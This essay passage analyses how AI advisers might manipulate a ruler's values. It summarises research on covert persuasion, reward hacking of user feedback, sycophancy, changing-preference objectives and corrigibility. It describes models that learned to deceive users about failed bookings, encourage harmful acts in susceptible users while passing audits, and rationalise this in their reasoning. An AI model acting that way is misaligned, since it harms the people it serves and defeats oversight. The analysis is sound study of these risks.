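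The adviser in this example changes what the president believes and does, but not her values. She still requires a probability of 50% before sending troops. If an adviser instead persuaded her to mind unnecessary deployments less, so that she required only 30%, she would send troops every time without any warning.

### An experiment with 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how well an AI model could steer people towards a goal they did not know about. Its nine studies, with 10,101 participants, covered public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated a policy, a pair of investments or a pair of health supplements on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to shift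 their view in one direction.

Under explicit steering, the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Under non-explicit steering, it had the same kind of covert goal but instructions not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. A control group read information cards instead. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition, consulting an adviser or giving up part of their bonus.

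Akbulut and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high with the model as with the cards. Each cell below gives the figure for explicit steering first, then the figure for non-explicit steering. An asterisk marks a result whose 95% confidence interval includes 1, the ratio at which the odds are the same with the model as with the cards.

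| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides to agree with the model or cards | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Held an existing view more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Gave up or risked money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

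On public policy, for example, 46% of participants who started on the other side switched after talking to the model under non-explicit steering, compared with 31% of those who read the cards. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the cards were unusually persuasive and participants found the model repetitive.

The researchers also counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in the public policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet explicit steering was not significantly more effective on public policy, though it did have an advantage on some measures of belief in finance and health. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while blaming outsiders and casting doubt on other sources of information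 were associated with more. These are correlations, so the cues may not have caused the differences, but Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict success. A government that screened the president's adviser only for appeals to guilt might therefore approve a system that was very good at changing her views.

The study is less useful for separating manipulation from honest advice. The cards were one-sided too, so the odds ratios compare slanted conversations with slanted reading. No participant talked to a model set up to give balanced advice. Participants also talked to the model only briefly, so the results are weak evidence about how a president's values might change over six years.

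### What the rules would cover

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses and creating false impressions, including through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It also suggests that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

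The adviser in Version A would comply with these rules, even if an accurate report of a massacre frightened the president. The advisers in Versions C and D would break the rule on selective emphasis, and they could hardly disclose their methods without losing their influence. The adviser in Version B would go against other parts of the constitution, which discourage flattery and any reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection. But by her sixth year the president might well endorse her reliance on the adviser.

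OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec forbids the company's models from steering users in pursuit of the models' own agenda. It counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering, so it clearly covers Version C. Version B involves no agenda, but the Model Spec has a separate rule against sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. In Version D, the agenda belongs to the company. The Model Spec also limits models to goals that follow from the instructions they are supposed to obey, which rules out a secret preference between politicians.

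On paper, both documents cover every bad version of the president's adviser, but they describe what the companies are aiming for in training. In Version C the training failed, and in Version D the company chose to break its own rules. The documents are probably most useful in Version B, where the developers did not want to influence the president and would have a reason to correct the fault once they noticed it.

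Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. The ban applies only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

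Version D is the easiest to bring under Article 5, because the company slanted the briefings on purpose. A prosecutor would still have to show significant harm, which would be easier if the president's decision led to bloodshed than if parliament changed the law and she governed tolerably well. In Version C, no human had such a purpose. Before the EU settled the final text, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, proposed interpreting purpose in terms of the AI system's own reasoning or planning, which would let the ban cover Version C.

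Version B is the hardest case, because the adviser planned only to please her. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute intention to an AI system, including its designers' intentions and the harm they could have foreseen, as in the law of negligence. If courts accepted foreseeable harm as a basis for intention, they could apply Article 5 to developers who knew that training on approval tends to produce agreeable reports. *Manipulation and the AI Act* also points out that harm can accumulate over time, which matters here because no single briefing did much damage. But the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which might include a president's briefing system.

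### Whether manipulation is easier than defence

Enforcing any of these rules requires someone to recognise manipulation. Wei Dai argued in 2018 that manipulators have an advantage here, because AI systems learn most easily when their developers can measure success. Someone training a system to manipulate can check whether the target has adopted the desired values or behaviour. Someone training a system to defend the target has to judge whether each message was manipulation or useful information, and it is unclear how to tell. Cutting the president off from all outside contact would protect her from manipulators, but also prevent her from learning things that might improve her values.

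Dai also thought that AI systems with simple goals would have an advantage over systems serving people with complicated values and moral doubts. This is presumably because a system whose only goal is to avoid replacement has a clear target, whereas a president who is unsure about term limits can't tell a defender which view to protect.

When Akbulut and colleagues used an AI model to identify manipulative cues, they found that manipulation can be hard to recognise. The model was about 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by experts, but only 57% accurate on a set of harder cases labelled by other people.

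The best reply to Dai is that success is easy to measure only when it comes quickly. An advertiser can count thousands of clicks in a day. An AI adviser trying to change a president's belief in term limits gets one result from one president after six years, which is far too little data for ordinary training. It could practise on other users or on simulated people, but what it learned might not work on her. In the DeepMind study, participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. The model used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones.

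Defenders can practise detecting manipulation without involving the president. Auditors can check the AI adviser's briefings on invented events. Because they made up the facts, they know the right answer and don't need a definition of manipulation. Rival advisers might also help by pointing out what a briefing omitted.

A patient manipulator could respond by measuring smaller changes. Every morning it could check which reports the president opened, what she asked about and how she spoke of her successor, and learn from those signs long before she made a decision. Defenders could watch the same signs, but they would have to separate changes caused by the adviser's slant from those caused by the news.

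## Whether training gives AI systems a reason to change their users

Unlike a manipulator with some further aim, the adviser in Version B sought only the president's approval, yet its briefings changed her mind. The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses social media to explain how this can happen in his book *Human Compatible*. Companies typically design the algorithms that choose posts to get as many clicks as possible. An algorithm can get clicks by showing people what they already like, but Russell argues that it can get more by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm gets more clicks if its users become more extreme. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found this claim bold and surprising, and asked in *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* whether anyone had evidence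 for it.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe a news service scored on how accurately it predicts its readers' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, by changing readers' interests, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. The designers would consider the last two methods cheating, but they specified only the score, not how to achieve it. The same problem can arise whenever developers train a system on human feedback, because the system may score higher by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

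An incentive of this kind can exist without affecting what a system does. For example, a system that learns only from the next click isn't rewarded for changing a reader's tastes over the next month. Krueger and colleagues tested whether small changes in training could make a system act on such an incentive. They used a game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Always cooperating earns an average of 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for never cooperating. But the researchers set up the learners to maximize only their points in the current round, so the learners should never have cooperated.

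Ordinary learning methods behaved as intended. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large groups trained this way often learned to cooperate, which meant giving up points now for points later.

Q-learning, a common learning method, went wrong in three of five runs without any such selection. Its choices came in streaks, so when it cooperated it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, and it credited the current choice with the benefit of the previous one. The president's adviser could make the same mistake. If it sends flattering briefings from Monday to Thursday, the first three may put her in a mood to enjoy the fourth. Training on each morning's rating separately would then credit Thursday's briefing with the effect of all four.

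Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose articles made readers more interested in similar articles. Selecting the most accurate recommenders improved accuracy, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The researchers had built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the result shows that training can exploit such influence but doesn't show how strong it is in real life. They tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

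### A model in which the person can change

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible states of the world, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this model so that the reward function can change too. Their version has five parts:

- S is the set of possible states of the world.
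- Θ is the set of possible states of the person's mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the AI system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in world state s and state of mind θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to that step.

For the president, s is the condition of the country, θ is what she currently wants and believes, and a is the day's selection of thirty reports. She may score the same selection differently in her sixth year than in her first because θ has changed.

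A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and the horizon H is the number of steps over which training adds up the score. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose. One of them adds up the scores the person gives at each moment, in whatever state of mind she is in by then:

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

They argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over time come closest to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

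The model also gives a precise meaning to the no-AI baseline. Let π₀ be the policy of always doing nothing. The baseline is the probability of each possible sequence of states of mind under that policy:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀)

A policy influences the person if it makes these probabilities different. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy π* that scores best under it does so:

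P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁ | π₀)

The word "every" matters because if even one of the best policies left the president as she would have been anyway, training could settle on that one. The definition does not require the influence to be harmful. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately include side effects, so an objective can create an influence incentive even if the system has no plan to change anyone.

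### Bob's scores

Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories shows how the incentive depends on the horizon. He gives these scores at each step:

| Bob's state of mind | The system does nothing | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Showing Bob the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist from the next step, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original state. He starts in the original state, so the totals are:

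| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 10 | −100 |
| Two steps | 10 + 10 = 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| Three steps | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

In each row, no mix of the two actions scores higher than the better one alone. The system does best by leaving Bob alone when its horizon is one or two steps, and by immediately turning him into a conspiracy theorist when it is three or more, because his later approval then outweighs his initial objection.

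Scoring the change much lower than −100, to reflect how bad it is for Bob, would not solve the problem, because any fixed penalty would be too small over a long enough horizon. Carroll and colleagues point out that if the original Bob could keep raising his penalty to prevent this, the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and neither would ever have reason to stop. A defender of the objective could instead accept the result and say that Bob really is better off. That assumes his scores before and after the change are on the same scale and can be added together, which philosophers dispute.

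Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer nudges her to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge, but exercising gives her energy and she then wants more nudges. Many people would find this influence more acceptable than the influence on Bob, so the mathematics can establish that the system has an incentive to change its user, but not whether the change is bad.

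### Theorem 1

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with finitely many states, no randomness and two possible states of mind. The person starts in the original state of mind, θ_A, and one action can move him permanently to a changed one, θ_B. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average score per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and state of mind θ. Let s₀ be the state of the world at the start and s_B its state just after the change. Theorem 1 says that there is an influence incentive over any sufficiently long horizon if some policy π satisfies

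r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π_A, s₀, θ_A) > ε

Here ε is a positive number, and the maximum is taken over all policies π_A that never change the person.

If the system can satisfy the changed person better on average than it could ever satisfy the original one, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes him. To prove this, the researchers construct a policy that makes the change as soon as possible and then follows π. Making the change may cause a loss, but the loss occurs only once, whereas the benefit continues at every later step.

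Bob's average score is 100 if the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist and 10 if it leaves him alone. The theorem doesn't strictly cover his case, because he returns to his original state whenever the system does nothing, but the three-step calculation gives the same result. The president might also return to her original views, but the system could still have an incentive to change them, as long as keeping her new views in place earns better ratings than letting her revert.

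### Why changing the horizon does not solve the problem

Training systems only on immediate approval might avoid the problem in Bob's case, but it can encourage clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click but makes the reader trust the service less afterwards. In Carroll and colleagues' version of this example, a system that counts only the next click shows clickbait to a trusting reader, while one that plans further ahead shows real news to protect future clicks. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

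But a longer horizon can make new kinds of influence possible. Getting a reader addicted, for example, might take weeks to increase the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues construct an example in which influence becomes possible at a horizon of two steps but is worthwhile only from six to fifteen. Developers who tested only horizons of five and twenty steps would miss the influence. A long horizon doesn't even eliminate clickbait completely, because a system that can predict when it will stop gains nothing at the last step from keeping the reader's trust.

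For the president, the equivalent of clickbait is an exaggerated report of unrest that holds her attention until she learns the truth. An adviser trained on a single morning's ratings might send it. An adviser trained on a year of ratings would have a reason to avoid exaggerations she is likely to discover, but no reason to avoid slanted selections of news she never notices.

### How this could produce Version B

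In Version B the president already liked reports that portrayed her as indispensable, so the adviser did not have to accept lower approval at first by selecting them. It could have selected them only to earn that morning's approval, and her wish to stay in office could have developed as a side effect. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, the adviser had an influence incentive if every selection that earned the highest approval would also have changed her.

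A more modest president would need a longer horizon. Suppose she gives a balanced briefing 6 out of 10. She finds the flattering reports embarrassing and gives them 3 for the first hundred mornings, but then grows used to them and gives them 7. After 400 mornings the totals are equal:

400 × 6 = 100 × 3 + 300 × 7 = 2,400

Training on a year of ratings would favour balanced briefings, while training on ratings from a four-year term would favour flattering ones. The eventual gain from flattery is only one point a morning, but it adds up over the roughly 2,190 mornings of a six-year presidency.

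The horizon also affects how the adviser responds if the president starts to recover. An adviser trained on each morning's rating would go along with her new curiosity about peaceful provinces, but one trained over several years might discourage that curiosity if she had given higher ratings before it began. Similarly, with three or more steps remaining, the system in Bob's example does best by turning him back into a conspiracy theorist whenever he recovers. An adviser trained only for approval could therefore behave much like the one in Version C, although it has no preference about who is president.

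### Training on a thumbs-up

Researchers have found some evidence for Russell's argument in simulations. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes work from one of its laboratories in which some recommender systems shifted users' preferences. The researchers proposed a way for companies to choose systems that keep preferences closer to how they would naturally develop. Carroll and colleagues still consider it an open question whether recommender systems in real use learn to influence users in harmful ways over the long term.

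Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave feedback, which the researchers converted into a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the process with new conversations. They used about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

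| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | Claim that it succeeded, or discourage the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
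| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training. The advice setting is closest to Russell's argument, because the model gained by changing what users did next. Simulated users who took the harmful step enjoyed it, which could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this set-up was unrealistic.

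In the therapy setting, the researchers also tested what happened when only some users rewarded harmful advice. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when it was not told outright that they were gullible. This matters for the president because her ratings would be a tiny share of any large training set. A model could learn from other people who enjoy hearing that they are indispensable, and then treat her as one of them.

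The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible. Auditors who tested the president's adviser on ordinary questions might likewise find nothing wrong.

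Reading the adviser's reasoning might not help much either. When Williams and colleagues let a model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). They could not tell whether the written reasoning reflected how the model had arrived at its replies.

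Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so the result was not peculiar to Llama. But the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers trained over as many as ten steps, training was unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The experiments are good evidence that models can learn to exploit a person's approval, but much weaker evidence that they can learn to change someone's values over years.

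### Sycophancy in deployed models

Developers usually train language models on paid annotators' judgments, either alongside users' ratings or in place of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

If people prefer agreement, training on their preferences can amplify it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data collected by Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. According to Shapira and others, as summarised in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026),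 if replies that endorse the user's view already tend to score well, the reward model learns to give credit for endorsement, and further training produces more of it.

A small bias towards agreement in the reward can make a model agree much more often. In a standard form of RLHF, developers reward high scores but penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If agreeing scores d points more than disagreeing and the penalty has strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(d/β). Suppose a model originally agrees half the time, agreement scores 0.2 points more, and β is 0.1. The odds rise from 1 to e² ≈ 7.4, so the model now agrees about 88% of the time.

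Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that sycophancy is widespread in AI models. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes the ELEPHANT benchmark, which measures how far models protect a user's self-image. On average, eleven models did this 45 percentage points more often than humans. In 48% of moral conflicts, they supported whichever side the user took. Another study, covering 17 models, found that alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it. A more capable adviser might therefore flatter the president less than these results suggest.

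Research on what triggers sycophancy found that users reliably produced it by simply stating their opinion, while claiming to be an expert made almost no difference. The president might therefore get a more honest assessment by asking for it before giving her own view.

Developers have also encountered the problem in their products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after the model became too flattering to be reliable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites OpenAI and others as suggesting that training signals favouring agreeable replies may make sycophancy worse.

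Researchers disagree about whether better training can fix this. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that more preference data cannot, because asking people which of two replies is better doesn't separate better replies from those that are only more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a correction that stops training from increasing agreement with the user's position and otherwise changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible. That might prevent an adviser from endorsing the president's stated opinions too readily. But in Version B the adviser flatters her mainly through its choice of reports, and a correction aimed at stated opinions might miss that.

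Sycophancy also differs from preference shaping, because a sycophantic adviser gives the president what she already likes, which may or may not change what she wants later. The experiments support the first part of Version B, in which approval leads the adviser to select agreeable reports. They do not test whether six years of such reports would make a president want a third term.

### From an incentive to an adviser's behaviour

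A sceptic can object that an incentive in a training objective is not a goal in the trained system. Even if an AI adviser would score higher by changing the president's values, it may not have learned this or acquired the goal of changing them.

This objection is strong against anyone who uses Russell's argument to predict the adviser in Version C, which has a lasting aim and plans around it. It is weaker against Version B, where training only has to make agreeable briefings more common, because an adviser can change the president's values without having a theory of them.

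The sceptic can also say that no developer trains a model on one ruler's approval over six years. An annotator comparing two replies usually knows nothing about the president, and the model usually has no information about the annotator. Williams and colleagues agree that this makes annotators harder to exploit than users, because the model can learn only what works on annotators in general. But they say annotators can still be exploited, and cite a study by Wen and others that found similar effects with real people in lower-stakes tasks. On present evidence, ordinary training gives a model a reason to please people and perhaps to mislead them, but little reason to spend years changing one person.

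Memory and personalisation weaken this reassurance. An adviser that remembers what pleased the president can use that to select her reports, even if nobody retrains it. Memory alone does not create an influence incentive, since a system trained only for accuracy could use it to correct her mistakes. But when developers also train on users' ratings, the model can learn which kinds of people reward which kinds of replies, then use its memory to work out which kind of person the president is. Williams and colleagues suggest that users might train a model, deliberately or not, to behave harmfully only when it recognises their profile.

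Continual learning, in which a system keeps updating after its release, would bring the adviser closer to Carroll and colleagues' model. The president's ratings would change the adviser, the adviser's reports would change her, and her next ratings would reflect both changes. Each update might use only one day's ratings, but Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would not reliably prevent the adviser from learning to influence later ratings. If the supplier ran several versions of the adviser and kept the ones with the highest approval after a year, it would select for effects that take a year to appear.

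A government could forbid the supplier from training the adviser on the president's ratings, which would remove the most direct link between her approval and the adviser's behaviour. But she might still decide every year whether to renew the contract. A supplier whose adviser had won her approval would be more likely to keep it, and other suppliers would have a reason to copy that adviser.

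## Which of a changing ruler's wishes an obedient system should follow

A government that keeps the president's ratings out of training still has to tell the supplier what the adviser should aim for. An instruction to do what she wants, which is roughly how Christiano defined intent alignment, is incomplete if her wants can change. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food.

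A president could order her AI adviser in her first month never to help her stay beyond two terms, whatever she says later, and then cancel the order in her sixth year. The cancellation may reflect experience or flattery, so always following the latest order will sometimes be wrong, as will always following the earliest. An instruction to obey her must therefore specify when her wishes count and which influences may have shaped them.

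Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best when judged from every state of mind the person could reach. Someone then has to decide which states of mind count, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

### Eight objectives

Suppose that each year the adviser gives the president balanced briefings, flattering briefings or none. She starts with her original views. A year of flattery changes them, and a year of balanced briefings or none keeps her original views or restores them. She gives these invented scores:

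| President's state of mind | Balanced | Flattering | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Changed | 4 | 7 | 6 |

Let rₜ(θ) be the score the ruler would give to the briefings of year t in state of mind θ. Her state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ in year t, and θ_H at the end. P₀ is a probability in the no-AI baseline, where the adviser does nothing. Under the first seven objectives, the adviser picks the policy with the highest expected score.

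| Objective | What counts | What the president's adviser does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | Flatters her every year, for 3 + 5 × 7 = 38. Balanced briefings would earn 6 × 6 = 36 | It rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final | Σ rₜ(θ_H) | Flatters her every year, for 6 × 7 = 42, because her last self judges all six years | It ignores any objection she has since dropped |
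| Initial | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | Gives balanced briefings, for 36 | It serves her first values for ever, and may change her anyway |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) rₜ(θ) | Gives balanced briefings, because without an adviser she would have kept her original views | It cannot help her develop better than she would have alone, and may change her anyway |
| Constrained | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave her development as it would have been | Gives balanced briefings, provided they change nothing | It forbids good influence along with bad |
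| Myopic | rₜ(θₜ), one year at a time | Gives balanced briefings, but would flatter her if she had already changed | It overlooks later harm, such as lost trust |
| Privileged | Σ rₜ(θ*), for one chosen state of mind θ* | Gives balanced briefings if the developers choose her original views, and flatters her if they choose the changed ones | Somebody has to choose θ* |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every θ must score the policy at least as high as having no adviser | Gives no briefings | It often permits nothing else |

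Developers already use rough equivalents of several of these objectives. According to Carroll and colleagues, training on annotators' judgments resembles the final objective, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed their preferences. Learning a person's preferences once and then training a system on them for a long time is closer to the initial objective.

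The real-time objective can go wrong even when the president's two selves agree. Suppose the changed president scores balanced briefings at 9 and flattering ones at 8, while the original scores stay at 6 and 3. She now prefers balanced briefings in both states of mind. Yet the adviser earns most by flattering her for five years and giving balanced briefings only in the last:

3 + 4 × 8 + 9 = 44

Balanced briefings throughout would still earn 36. The changed president just gives higher scores, so the adviser gains by keeping her changed. Carroll and colleagues construct a similar case and think the system should respect what the person wants in every state of mind. Someone who cares only about the president's satisfaction could accept keeping her changed, but would be overruling her at every point in her life.

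### Serving the first values for ever

The initial objective gives the adviser no credit for pleasing a changed president. Its main danger is lock-in, in which a system keeps a person's values where they were when it learned them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will go on showing him conspiracy theories, and if he somehow recovers, it will convert him back. Learning his preferences again every year may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man with unhealthy patterns of thought and goes on encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

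Lock-in appeals most to people who like the values the ruler started with. The president began with a belief in term limits, so an adviser that preserved her original values would have protected the constitution. But suppose a general seizes power convinced that critical journalists belong in prison, then begins to have doubts in his fourth year, when the police arrest an old friend of his. An adviser faithful to his original values would pick reports that restored his conviction. An adviser that followed his changing moods might do the country less harm.

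Elections limit the damage from lock-in in a democracy, because voters can replace a ruler with bad values even if she never changes her mind. Lock-in matters most when nobody can remove the ruler, since the country's best hope of change may be that he changes his mind. Such a ruler is also well placed to insist that his AI systems preserve his values.

### Why ignoring her changes does not prevent them

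An AI adviser may change a person's wishes even if it isn't rewarded for doing so. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he never gets round to it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet, he will hate it. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he now scores every further step at −10. The change in his wishes is a side effect of making him a poet, which is the only way to fulfil his ambition.

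The later Derek can't easily complain that the earlier one was misinformed, because the earlier one had accepted that he might be unhappy. But it seems harsh to hold a man for life to an ambition he no longer has.

The president's greatest wish in her first year might have been to finish her school reform. If she fights hardest for it when she believes nobody else could finish it, an adviser loyal to that wish has a reason to encourage the belief. By the time the reform passes, the belief may have left her unwilling to leave office. In her first year, she might not have accepted that change in herself, even to get the reform passed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express what people want their future wishes to be, and suggest adding one.

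*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tries to remove the reward a system gets from changing someone's preferences. A flattering briefing can raise the adviser's score by pleasing the president as she is, or by changing her so that later briefings please her more. A path-specific objective counts only the first effect. In the example above, flattery earns 7 a year only after it has changed her. Scored by the preferences she would have had without it, six years of flattery earn 6 × 3 = 18, half as much as balanced briefings, so the adviser no longer has a reason to flatter her.

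Carroll and colleagues place this approach under natural shifts, because it judges the system by the preferences the person would have had anyway. This avoids some lock-in because the president can still change her mind for reasons unrelated to the adviser. But it doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant still makes him a poet.

Ignoring the person's reactions can also make a system worse at serving her. In the clickbait example, a natural-shifts system never stops showing misleading headlines, because it scores each one as a trusting reader would, even though its earlier headlines have destroyed the real reader's trust. An adviser built this way might keep sending the president exaggerated warnings, each written as if she had not received the earlier ones.

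### A veto for every state of mind

Under the unambiguously desirable objective, the adviser may use a policy only if it is at least as good as having no adviser, judged by the values of every state of mind the president could reach. Among these policies, it must choose one that can't be improved for any state of mind without making things worse for another. Carroll and colleagues designed this objective to permit influence that everyone concerned would welcome. Taylor, for instance, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think that staying undecided is worst, so the system may talk Taylor into either career.

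The president's original and changed selves have no such common ground. Compared with no briefings, a year of balanced briefings raises the original president's score by 1 point and lowers the changed president's by 2. A year of flattering briefings lowers the original president's score by 2 and raises the changed president's by 1. Either kind lowers their combined total, so no mixture can leave both at least as well off as silence, and the adviser gives no briefings for all six years.

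The veto extends to states of mind that only the adviser could produce. The flattered president can block the balanced briefings that would keep her from ever existing. Designers could deny her a veto, but they would then be deciding which of the president's selves are legitimate, which the objective was meant to avoid. Doing nothing also has effects, because the ruler will probably ask someone else. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if inaction is the only option that survives the veto, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

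The researchers conclude that all eight objectives either risk causing undesirable influence or are too cautious to be very useful, and that there may be no definitive account of the best behaviour when preferences change. Their evidence consists of small invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would, and don't rule out a ninth objective that does better. They also assume that the system already knows what the person would want in every state of mind. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change even without a theory. When the person is a ruler, though, an acceptable compromise has to satisfy the millions of people she governs.

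### Which president can correct the adviser

Corrigibility is attractive because developers might not have to choose an objective in advance if the president could correct the adviser whenever it went wrong. But she will use this power, like her power to dismiss the adviser, only if she still wants to after the adviser has influenced her values.

Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, imagines an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photo albums so that he can decide how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can skew the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A loyal valet would bring a representative selection. But suppose the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have done in his prime, and he is seriously mistaken about what he was like then. The valet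 could try to keep the present man in control, or the man he was, or the man he imagines he was.

Armstrong argues that a list of forbidden tricks would not settle this, because a capable AI might produce the same result through a gentle and enjoyable conversation. He thinks the AI would have to compare what the person ends up valuing with what that person ideally should value. That requires solving the problem of human values, and he thinks corrigibility adds little once that problem is solved. He still considers moderate forms of corrigibility useful until then.

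Paul Christiano replied that a user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve and, if it says it is trying to make the user value something, tell it to stop. Lying would be a much more blatant failure, and further questions might expose the lie. Christiano had argued that corrigibility has a "basin of attraction", meaning that a roughly corrigible system helps people find its remaining faults and so becomes more corrigible.

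Wei Dai answered that an honest AI could mislead the user even if it passed such questioning. If its understanding of moral philosophy were slightly biased, it could offer to explain the arguments on both sides, answer every question truthfully and still leave the user with a mistaken value.

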